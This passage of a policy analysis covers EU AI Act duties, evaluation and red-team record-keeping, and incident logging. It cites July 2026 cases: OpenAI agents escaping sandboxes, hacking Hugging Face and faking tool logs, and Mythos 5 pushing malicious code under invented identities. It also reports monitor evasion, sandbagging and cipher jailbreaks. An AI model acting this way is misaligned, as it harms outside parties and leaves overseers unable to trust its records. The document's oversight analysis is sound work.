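Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

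### What signatories must record about evaluations

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires this report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The signatory must describe the tests and tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. Where possible, it must also compare scores with human performance and across model versions and settings.

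The word "all" makes this stronger than New York's repealed clause on test records, because a signatory would struggle to justify reporting only the last of several runs. The signatory could still argue that the earlier runs were irrelevant debugging runs.

The code also requires signatories to try at least as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as the attackers they are worried about, and to give the model tools similar to those it will have in real products. For example, if criminals could cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, a test using only ordinary prompts would not be enough. Signatories must also use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

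The Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. If a model behaves dangerously in 1% of runs, five random transcripts have only about a 5% chance of including an example (1 − 0.99⁵). The AI Office would need about 300 transcripts for a 95% chance.

The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample of transcripts later. A signatory that had deleted most of its transcripts couldn't provide one, so this clause implies a duty to keep them, but the code doesn't specify for how long. The ten-year retention period, which starts when the model goes on the market, covers a "detailed description" of the evaluations, including results, but doesn't mention the transcripts.

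Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, though they may wait to compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. That saves work, but an explanation that staff assemble two years after a release is weaker evidence than one they signed at the time. For the same reason, drug laboratories must record their work as they do it.

### What an incident report contains, and when it is due

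Signatories must track and document the following about each serious incident, to the best of their knowledge:

- when it started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved, and what material shows its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do
- the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
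- any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

The initial report can leave out the last two items, which usually take longer to establish. Its deadline depends on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
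| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. The company can't wait for proof, because the duty to report also applies when it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood".

Suppose a developer learns on March 1, 2027 that its agent has broken into a software company's network. The initial report is due by March 6. If the developer files it that day, the first update is due by April 3, and further updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If it is resolved on June 1, the final report is due by July 31. The developer must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

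The five-day rule covers events that the state laws mostly don't cover, such as a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. The code lists theft of weights explicitly, so a signatory would have a weak case for disputing this. It could argue that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches and that, under the code, the Act's definitions prevail.

### How close this comes to an internal records duty

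The state laws essentially require developers only to report critical safety incidents. Article 55 requires developers to track and document incidents as well as report them. According to the code's introduction, this is because information about the events leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. Signatories therefore accept that they need processes for recording relevant information before a serious incident occurs.

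They also promise to give these processes enough resources, which makes this a systems duty as well. They must look for incidents in outside sources such as police reports, the news and social media, and tell users how to report one. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for a company to benefit from poor monitoring. Under the code, as under the American rule on workplace injuries, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

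A developer that breaks the state laws' retention clauses may face no specific penalty, but the Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties under Article 55. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests, which gives them a reason to keep the records they would need to answer.

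The EU rules don't require a full incident log. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. An agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox could qualify, depending on what the agent would have done outside. One company might count every attempt, and another only those that nearly succeeded.

Signatories also don't have to report a near miss on its own. They must consider near misses when identifying risks, and a near miss may require them to update their Model Report or reassess their safety framework. They can't do this reliably without recording near misses, but the code doesn't expressly require a complete list. The European Commission (2025) confirmed in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that the Act doesn't define "incident" and doesn't require companies to report one unless it is serious.

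### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The agent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic became public just before that date. Both companies had privately told the Commission about them beforehand, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They were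 part of a round of questions to more than 30 AI companies, some of them Chinese, that also covered copyright.

On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she explained that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

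Her account is good evidence that a reporting duty works only if companies notice their incidents. But the gaps may also exist because companies noticed some incidents and decided that the Act didn't require reporting them. A log of every event, with the reason for reporting it or not, would let the Commission tell these two cases apart.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

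### The dispute over research and unreleased models

Any case against the two companies must address Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents escaped during tests and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them.

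A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico reports that the official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. This reading makes sense as policy, because researchers need freedom to experiment, but that is a poor reason to exempt a break-in at another company.

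It is harder to find in the text. Article 2(8) depends on whether the model is on the market yet, and doesn't mention where a test has its effects. It makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

The Commission would have a stronger case if the company tested a model that was already on sale in the EU, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model goes on sale. The company might answer that it was testing a different version. The outcome could then depend on whether the test records identify the exact version, and whether that version was similar enough to the one on sale to count as the same model.

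Bloomberg's sources suggest a further argument, that the escapes showed a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Recital 115 of the AI Act offers some support, since it refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. But recitals only explain the articles of an EU law and cannot override them, so the companies could reply that Article 2(8) still excludes the research itself.

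Even if a court accepted the official's reading, that reading would leave a gap in the records. The Act would begin to apply when the agent escaped, but the best evidence of why it escaped, such as the sandbox settings, earlier failed attempts and any warnings from staff, would come from before then. Signatories of the code have promised to track relevant information throughout a model's life, including development. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that it had no duty to keep this earlier evidence.

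The rules are least clear for models that a company never releases. The Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Recital 97 of the Act suggests that a model may also count as being on the market if a company's internal use of it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might qualify, while one that only runs experiments might not. California, New York and Illinois have clearer rules, which require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

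## Records of evaluations and red-teaming

The EU's code of practice covers evaluation records in more detail than any American state law, but it concentrates on the report that a developer sends to the AI Office. Checking that report requires the underlying records. New York's repealed clause would have required enough detail to repeat a test. That is a sensible minimum, but repeating a test can reproduce its mistakes as well as its score.

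### What an evaluation record has to contain

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model is good enough at hacking to need extra safeguards. It tests the model five times on each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The table shows an invented record of this test and, for each field, a mistake that the field can expose. Temperature is a setting that controls how much the model's output varies, and tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

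| Field | Invented entry | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint 7, which the company later released | The company tested an earlier, weaker version |
| Test items | 40 hacking tasks, version 2.1, with solutions | Someone swapped in harder tasks, which lowered the score |
| Prompts and tools | Full instructions; a terminal and Python, no internet | The model lacked a tool that an attacker would give it |
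| Safeguards | Refusal training on; nobody tried to get round it | The model declined tasks it could have solved |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; up to 2 million tokens per attempt | The model ran out of tokens halfway through |
| Number of runs | 5 attempts at each task, 200 in total | One unlucky run decided the result |
| Elicitation | 60 staff hours, using 15 separate practice tasks | Staff made little effort, so an able model looked weak |
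| Transcripts | All 200 | A tool broke, or the model cheated |
| Grader and its error rate | A program that checks the hidden text; no errors in 50 grades that staff checked by hand | The grader marked correct answers wrong |
| Excluded runs | 3 attempts that a power failure cut short; staff reran them | Staff threw out inconvenient results |
| Analysis code | The script that turned 200 grades into a score | Staff used a different formula from the one they had planned |
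| Decision | Rule from March 1: add safeguards at 20% or more. Score 18%, none added. Head of safety signed on March 20 | Someone moved the limit after seeing the score |

Many mistakes in evaluation reports are easy to make in good faith. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for published reports on chemical and biological tests and gives a reason for each. For example, it notes that language models used as graders tend to favour answers from their own model family, so a report should name the grading model and state how often it agreed with human experts. It also mentions that OpenAI changed a published set of biology questions from multiple-choice to open-ended to make it harder and more realistic. This was reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know about the change would wrongly compare the new scores with the old ones. The International Network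 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering the versions of a test, as programmers do with software, so that readers can tell which version produced each score.

Even a complete list of settings doesn't guarantee an exact repeat of an evaluation. The network's guide warns that a model's output can vary at a temperature of zero, partly because of how the provider's computers group requests. The original transcripts are therefore the only full evidence of what the model did.

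The decision field should contain more detail than it usually does. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. They also ask how much time staff had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed. Results that arrive the evening before a launch probably have little influence on the decision to release.

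### How two missing fields can hide a wrong conclusion

In the invented test, the model succeeded in 36 of 200 attempts, or 18%. This was just under the limit, so the company announced that its model wasn't good enough at hacking to need extra safeguards.

Someone who reads the transcripts finds that the model refused to start in 56 attempts because it had been trained to decline such requests. The grader counted each refusal as a failure. The model succeeded in 36 of the 144 attempts it started, or 25%. This is only a rough guide to its ability, since the tasks it refused may have been easier or harder than the others. The company therefore reruns the test on a version trained not to refuse, which succeeds in 52 of 200 attempts, or 26%. An attacker who stole the model or got round its refusals would have had a tool well above the company's limit.

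If the company had left out the fields on safeguards and transcripts, the rest of the record would still be accurate. An outsider could rerun the test on the released model and get about 18% again, because the released model refuses too. Either of the missing fields would have given the outsider a reason to look further.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the government body's own tests of AI models. The review found refusals and faults in how models used their tools, so even specialist evaluators can't assume that a failed attempt means a model lacks the ability being tested.

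Transcripts can also be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators estimated about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because computing environments had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their tool use. A developer should therefore record an agent's actions from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit the log, and note any gaps.

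### Red-team records

Developers have less guidance on recording red-teaming. The International Network's guide leaves it out, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that their criteria are not sufficient for it.

Suppose two testers, each with five years' experience breaking AI safeguards, spend 80 hours attacking a program that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The model keeps its refusal training, but the system that bans suspicious accounts is off. The testers log every attempt, including the failures. Engineers then retrain the blocking program on the successful prompts, and the testers try again.

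| Attack method | Attempts | Successes | New attempts after the fix | Successes after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 120 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Requests written in a cipher | 90 | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| Gradual build-up over a long conversation | 30 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Instructions hidden in images | 0 | – | 0 | – |

After the fix, none of the six original prompts worked, but four of the 60 new cipher requests succeeded, about 7%, the same rate as before. The engineers had blocked six prompts without repairing the weakness. If the testers had recorded only their successes and the fix, a manager would have seen six repaired jailbreaks and might have concluded that the safeguard was now sound. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors ask whether a fix addresses the root cause or only the specific prompts.

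A list of successes also can't show coverage, meaning which attacks the testers tried and how hard. The example lists no successes for role play or hidden images, but the testers attempted role play 120 times and never tested images. The number of failures matters too, because 30 failures with no successes are evidence against a common weakness, though they can't rule out a rare one. If long conversations worked one time in ten, 30 attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time, compared with about 55% if they worked one time in fifty.

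Two teams working independently can roughly estimate how many weaknesses they missed by comparing the ones they found. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and four are on both lists, then the second team found a third of what the first team found. Its 10 may therefore be about a third of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams found 18, leaving perhaps 12 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because this method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, and both teams are likely to miss the hardest ones.

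The attackers' skill and persistence can greatly change the result of a red-teaming test. Anthropic tested a monitor for reward hacking, which is when a model in training exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitor reliably caught around 90% of known hacks. Anthropic then let a model rewrite the detected hacks repeatedly while reading the monitor's reasoning, and around 40% of them fell below the monitor's severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, and readers can judge that for themselves because both tests were reported. With only the first figure, they would greatly overestimate the monitor's robustness against a determined attacker.

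### What developers publish now

Developers can use existing tools to keep these records. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software logs test runs, and the institute has worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, contributed to a joint paper on how to build such searches and check that they work. But the guidance is voluntary. CAISI describes its draft as a step towards voluntary adoption, and the International Network wrote its guide for outside evaluators rather than developers.

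Public reporting falls far short of these recommendations. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each combination of model, test and measure came with a few basic details needed to repeat the evaluation. At least one detail was missing in 96.5% of cases. Reports left out the temperature in 94% of cases and the maximum length of the model's output in 96%. No report on a test of agents described the plan and limits given to the agent.

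For 180 pairs of model and test that both a developer and an outside party had reported on, the developers' reports contained none of the basic details on average, while the outsiders' reports contained about 17%. The gap matters because 98% of all pairs had results from only one party, so readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had published results on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold does not account for random variation between runs.

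The study has limits as evidence about safety records. It collected results partly from leaderboards and community contributions, so it may have missed details that developers published elsewhere. It also found that outside reporting was more common for safety tests than for general or agent tests. And it can't show what developers keep privately, since a company with perfect internal files could still publish only a score.

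System cards, the long reports that companies publish with new models, explain more than a leaderboard does, but McCaslin and colleagues found that they often omit basic facts about methods. The problem is worse for some models whose weights anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the safety sections of these models' cards often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests or the failures that testers saw. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety-related words than those from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, although word counts don't measure the quality of the tests.

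McCaslin and colleagues' 28 criteria apply only to what a published report contains, so a developer could meet all of them and then delete its transcripts.

### Internal auditors and embedded assessors

Internal auditors are staff or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board. Most large listed companies have them. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should have them too, and list the evidence auditors would need, including unredacted red-team reports, detailed results of dangerous-capability tests, incident reports, and minutes of board discussions about risk.

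They also suggest a check for each kind of evidence, and some of these checks don't require much knowledge of AI. An auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the model that staff tested with one of the model the company released. If the fingerprints differ, staff tested a different version from the one released. The auditor can also look for a documented case in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a release. A framework that has never changed anything may be too weak, or no model may have come near its limits yet.

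Other checks need scarce expertise. Only a specialist can judge whether staff tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, and that judgment can go out of date within months as attackers learn new methods. In-house auditors, like the quality assurance units in drug laboratories, also work for the company whose tests they check, though reporting to the board gives them some independence from the staff who run those tests.

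Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. After METR's early projects at Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executives of both companies committed to hosting them, and Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to see evaluation transcripts, logs of elicitation work, incident logs and the records behind release decisions. With these records, an assessor can tell whether a reassuring result came from weak attacks or from a test that skipped part of the system.

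Assessors should also see tests from earlier in training. During one stage of training, OpenAI's o3 model went from mentioning that it might be in a test in 2% of cases to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can later stop mentioning this but still act as if it might be in a test. If a developer keeps only the results for the finished model, nobody can see how the frequency of these mentions rose and fell.

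Records alone are not enough, however. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's systems mislabel an agent's activity, so that it largely escaped monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Assessors therefore also need to test live systems and question the staff who run them. For now, they depend on promises from the companies, which can still decide how much to show them.

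### Dangerous details and trade secrets

The security risk in New York's repealed clause applies to any detailed file on a bioweapons test. A red-team log is also risky because part of it shows how to break the safeguard. Both may reveal how a developer trains and improves its models.

The main reply is to give different readers different copies. For the invented hacking test, the public could get the score, the settings and one harmless sample task. A regulator could get everything except working attack code, and specialists could read the full file in a secure room. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar division, in which general auditors read policies on ordinary company systems and technical evaluators examine red-team logs on computers with no outside network and no way to export data. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold dangerous details from the public if it gives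 them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

Other industries already let outsiders see confidential information under restrictions. In American patent cases, one side's experts may inspect the other's source code on a secured computer but can't take copies away. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that similar limits could make an assessor less of a risk to trade secrets, in some respects, than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

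Secrecy can even improve a test, because a model can't train on questions that nobody has published.

Even when access to records is restricted, a court may order their disclosure, as happened when Capital One had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Confidentiality agreements don't prevent this, so developers have a reason to share less with assessors. Each restriction on access also leaves fewer people to notice an error. If only three specialists may read a bioweapons file and all three make the same mistaken assumption, it could go unnoticed for years.

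### The cost of keeping and reading transcripts

Storing text is cheap. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, each transcript contains the equivalent of dozens of pages. If the 6,390 transcripts in the institute's review averaged 50 pages of 3,000 characters, they would take up just under one gigabyte. A million agent runs of two million tokens each would need about eight terabytes, which would cost a few hundred dollars a month at typical cloud prices. Copies of the computers that agents worked on would take far more space, so a developer might keep those only for serious incidents.

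The main expense is reading the records. METR and Redwood Research used AI systems to help analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries from the Hugging Face incident, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They had planned two days at OpenAI's offices but needed six. The AI systems were often unreliable, so people had to check the results. The $400,000 equals about 0.005% of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, a minor expense for a large developer, but it could be prohibitive for a small nonprofit. A law that relies on outside reviewers should therefore specify who pays for their computing.

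A duty to keep transcripts doesn't require anyone to read them all. Staff can read a random sample from each test, along with the failures and anything strange, and use an AI system to search the rest. The International Network recommends comparing the system's findings with human judgements on a sample, because an unreliable search can give false reassurance. If a new concern arises, the developer can search the old transcripts again, as Anthropic did when it looked for intrusions in July 2026.

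How long developers keep records matters more than how much they keep. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule had erased data that investigators needed, and they suggest keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days. Ninety days would be too short for evaluation transcripts. The earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions dated from April, about three months before the search, and nobody had flagged it.

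A reasonable rule would require developers to keep every transcript from a test that influenced a release decision for as long as the model is in use, and for some years afterwards. Developers could delete transcripts from debugging runs much sooner, but they should keep a one-line record of each run's date, settings, score and purpose. Otherwise, staff could get rid of an alarming result by calling the test a debugging run.

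## Incident logs, tested on the AI agent incidents of July 2026

Unlike an evaluation record, an incident log has to cover events that nobody planned. Two such events happened within three weeks of each other in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Investigators have published enough about both to check what a good log would have contained, and when.

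### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Agents could fetch software only through an internal package server. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
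| May 26 | Some reached the internet and used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face | Around this time, one team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 26–27 | Some gained administrator rights on the package server | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Their activity brought the server down | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline |
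| July 8 | They reached the internet again, a day after tests resumed | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| July 19 | They took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

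OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. The alert that led to the discovery was about the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have had to learn about the attack from Hugging Face.

### What the records showed and what was missing

Investigators reconstructed the attack mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from the copy of the board. Using both sets of records, investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could not have learned this from a single transcript, because each covers only one agent.

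The way staff chose transcripts affected METR's findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. METR revised its findings significantly after OpenAI added a set of 1,196 that included any agent that seemed to have used the board. METR also checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. A developer could run the same check every month without waiting for an incident.

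The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time and computing power to reconstruct them, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the systems it ran on. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

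METR found faked tool records in some transcripts, while OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two published accounts seem to disagree, but both could be true if OpenAI has another log that agents couldn't reach. A developer should decide in advance which record is authoritative and give that record to investigators.

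The records of what people decided are much less complete. OpenAI has published the advice its on-call staff gave on June 27, but not their reasons. METR couldn't supply the missing information because the agreed scope of its work excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation.

### Mythos 5 and the software project

AISI ran its test 122 times on seven models, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

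On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a public project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

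A review of every run then found 19 unsanctioned actions between July 25 and July 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one of 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its findings on August 4. In a statement that day, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said it looked forward to learning more from AISI. The transcripts were AISI's, so Anthropic couldn't have written a useful log entry without AISI's help. Contracts with outside testers should specify how quickly the testers must report an incident to the developer and which records they must share.

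The transcripts of what the agent wrote are not conclusive evidence of what it believed. At one point it judged that GitHub was probably real, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A log entry therefore shouldn't give the model's own explanation as the cause.

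Saved transcripts also let Anthropic restart models from a particular point in the original run to see what they would do next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is strong evidence that the attack was not a fluke, and Anthropic could not have obtained it from a written summary.

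METR couldn't do the same with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but a developer should still be able to run it under supervision for an investigation.

### Whether the state laws would require a report

Both events fall fairly clearly outside the first three parts of the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. Neither caused a death or an injury. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests losses on the required scale.

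The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic, so its behaviour doesn't qualify. Anthropic wouldn't have had to report the event to California, even though AISI had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world.

OpenAI's case is closer, because its agents faked records of their own actions. Three points are open to dispute.

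The first is whether the agents acted against OpenAI's controls or monitoring. METR found that they wanted to fool the scoring program rather than people. They expected the program to check whether they had solved each task in the permitted way, but METR understands that OpenAI never ran such a check. The better reading is probably that a model "uses deceptive techniques" whether or not they succeed, though a lawyer could argue that nobody can subvert a control that doesn't exist.

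The exclusion for evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour seems a poor fit here. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software, not whether it will deceive its developer. The instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw, so faking the record broke the rules of the test, even if, as OpenAI could argue, any hacking test invites a model to get round controls.

The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so it is hard to argue that the risk did not increase. But the faked records that METR found were small experiments, and the attack didn't depend on them.

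A cautious developer would report this event, but one that preferred not to would have reasonable arguments against reporting it. The deadline is also uncertain. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, California's 15-day reporting period ended on August 4. If the faked records made the incident reportable, the period may have started only when someone at OpenAI found them, and OpenAI hasn't published that date.

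Most of the events in these investigations belong in a log but would probably never require a report under the state definition.

| Event | Log it? | Report it to a state? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a note for other agents | Yes | No |
| Agents use strangers' credentials to write to Hugging Face in May | Yes | No, since nobody suffered an injury and the agents didn't deceive OpenAI |
| Responders trace an alert to a test and let it continue | Yes | No |
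| Agents gain administrator rights on the package server | Yes | Probably not |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Only if the deception rule applies |
| Agents fake records of their tool use | Yes | Arguable |
| Mythos 5 uses false identities to push malicious code | Yes | No, because it deceived outsiders |

### California's lawsuit and what OpenAI knew

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends heavily on what the company already knew, and OpenAI's account contains material that helps both sides.

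The state can point out that staff saw agents using the internet without permission in May, traced an alert to a hacking test in June, and found an administrator-level break-in on July 5. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later. The agents had also used other people's credentials at Hugging Face in May, though OpenAI hasn't said that anyone noticed at the time.

OpenAI can answer that it fixed the flaw it knew about, and that the agents then used another that nobody had known about. It also reports that the message board and its significance weren't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

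The point about leaders may not help OpenAI much, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. But separate teams can each know something without anyone being able to predict an attack on another company. Staff at Davis-Besse logged rust in the filters and acid in the coolers without connecting them. A shared log wouldn't have guaranteed that someone made the connection, but it would have shown the May and June events to the people who had to decide in July whether to resume testing.

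A log would also help a court judge the decision of June 27. As in the SolarWinds case, the court could conclude little from a single bad decision without knowing how many other alerts responders handled, and only the company could have that count.

### What to log, and how serious it is

Staff should open an entry when an agent does or tries to do something outside its permitted task, when a safeguard turns out to be off, or when nobody can explain what a model did. As with condition reports at a nuclear plant, they shouldn't need to know the cause first.

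There are too many automated alerts to log this way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and a second scan by Claude narrowed these to four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. If every flag had its own log entry, those four would have been hard to find. A developer should keep the flags in a separate automatic record and write one entry for each kind of behaviour in a test, with a count and links to the transcripts. The 1,200 agents on the message board would then need only one entry.

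For a near miss, the entry should state what prevented the harm. If a firewall blocked an agent, the developer's own protection worked. Mythos 5's code failed because a maintainer looked at it carefully, and AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. If only an outsider's caution stopped an event, the developer should rate it almost as severe as one that succeeded.

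A simple scale might have four levels.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Odd behaviour within the permitted limits | An agent leaves a note in shared storage | The team reviews it within a week |
| 2. A failed attempt to cross a limit | A firewall blocks an agent from the internet | Safety staff review it within a day |
| 3. A limit crossed or a safeguard off, with no outsider affected | An agent gains administrator rights on an internal server | Staff pause the run and tell the head of safety that day |
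| 4. An outsider affected, or saved only by luck or their own caution | Agents break into another company | Staff stop all similar runs, tell the chief executive and warn the outsider |

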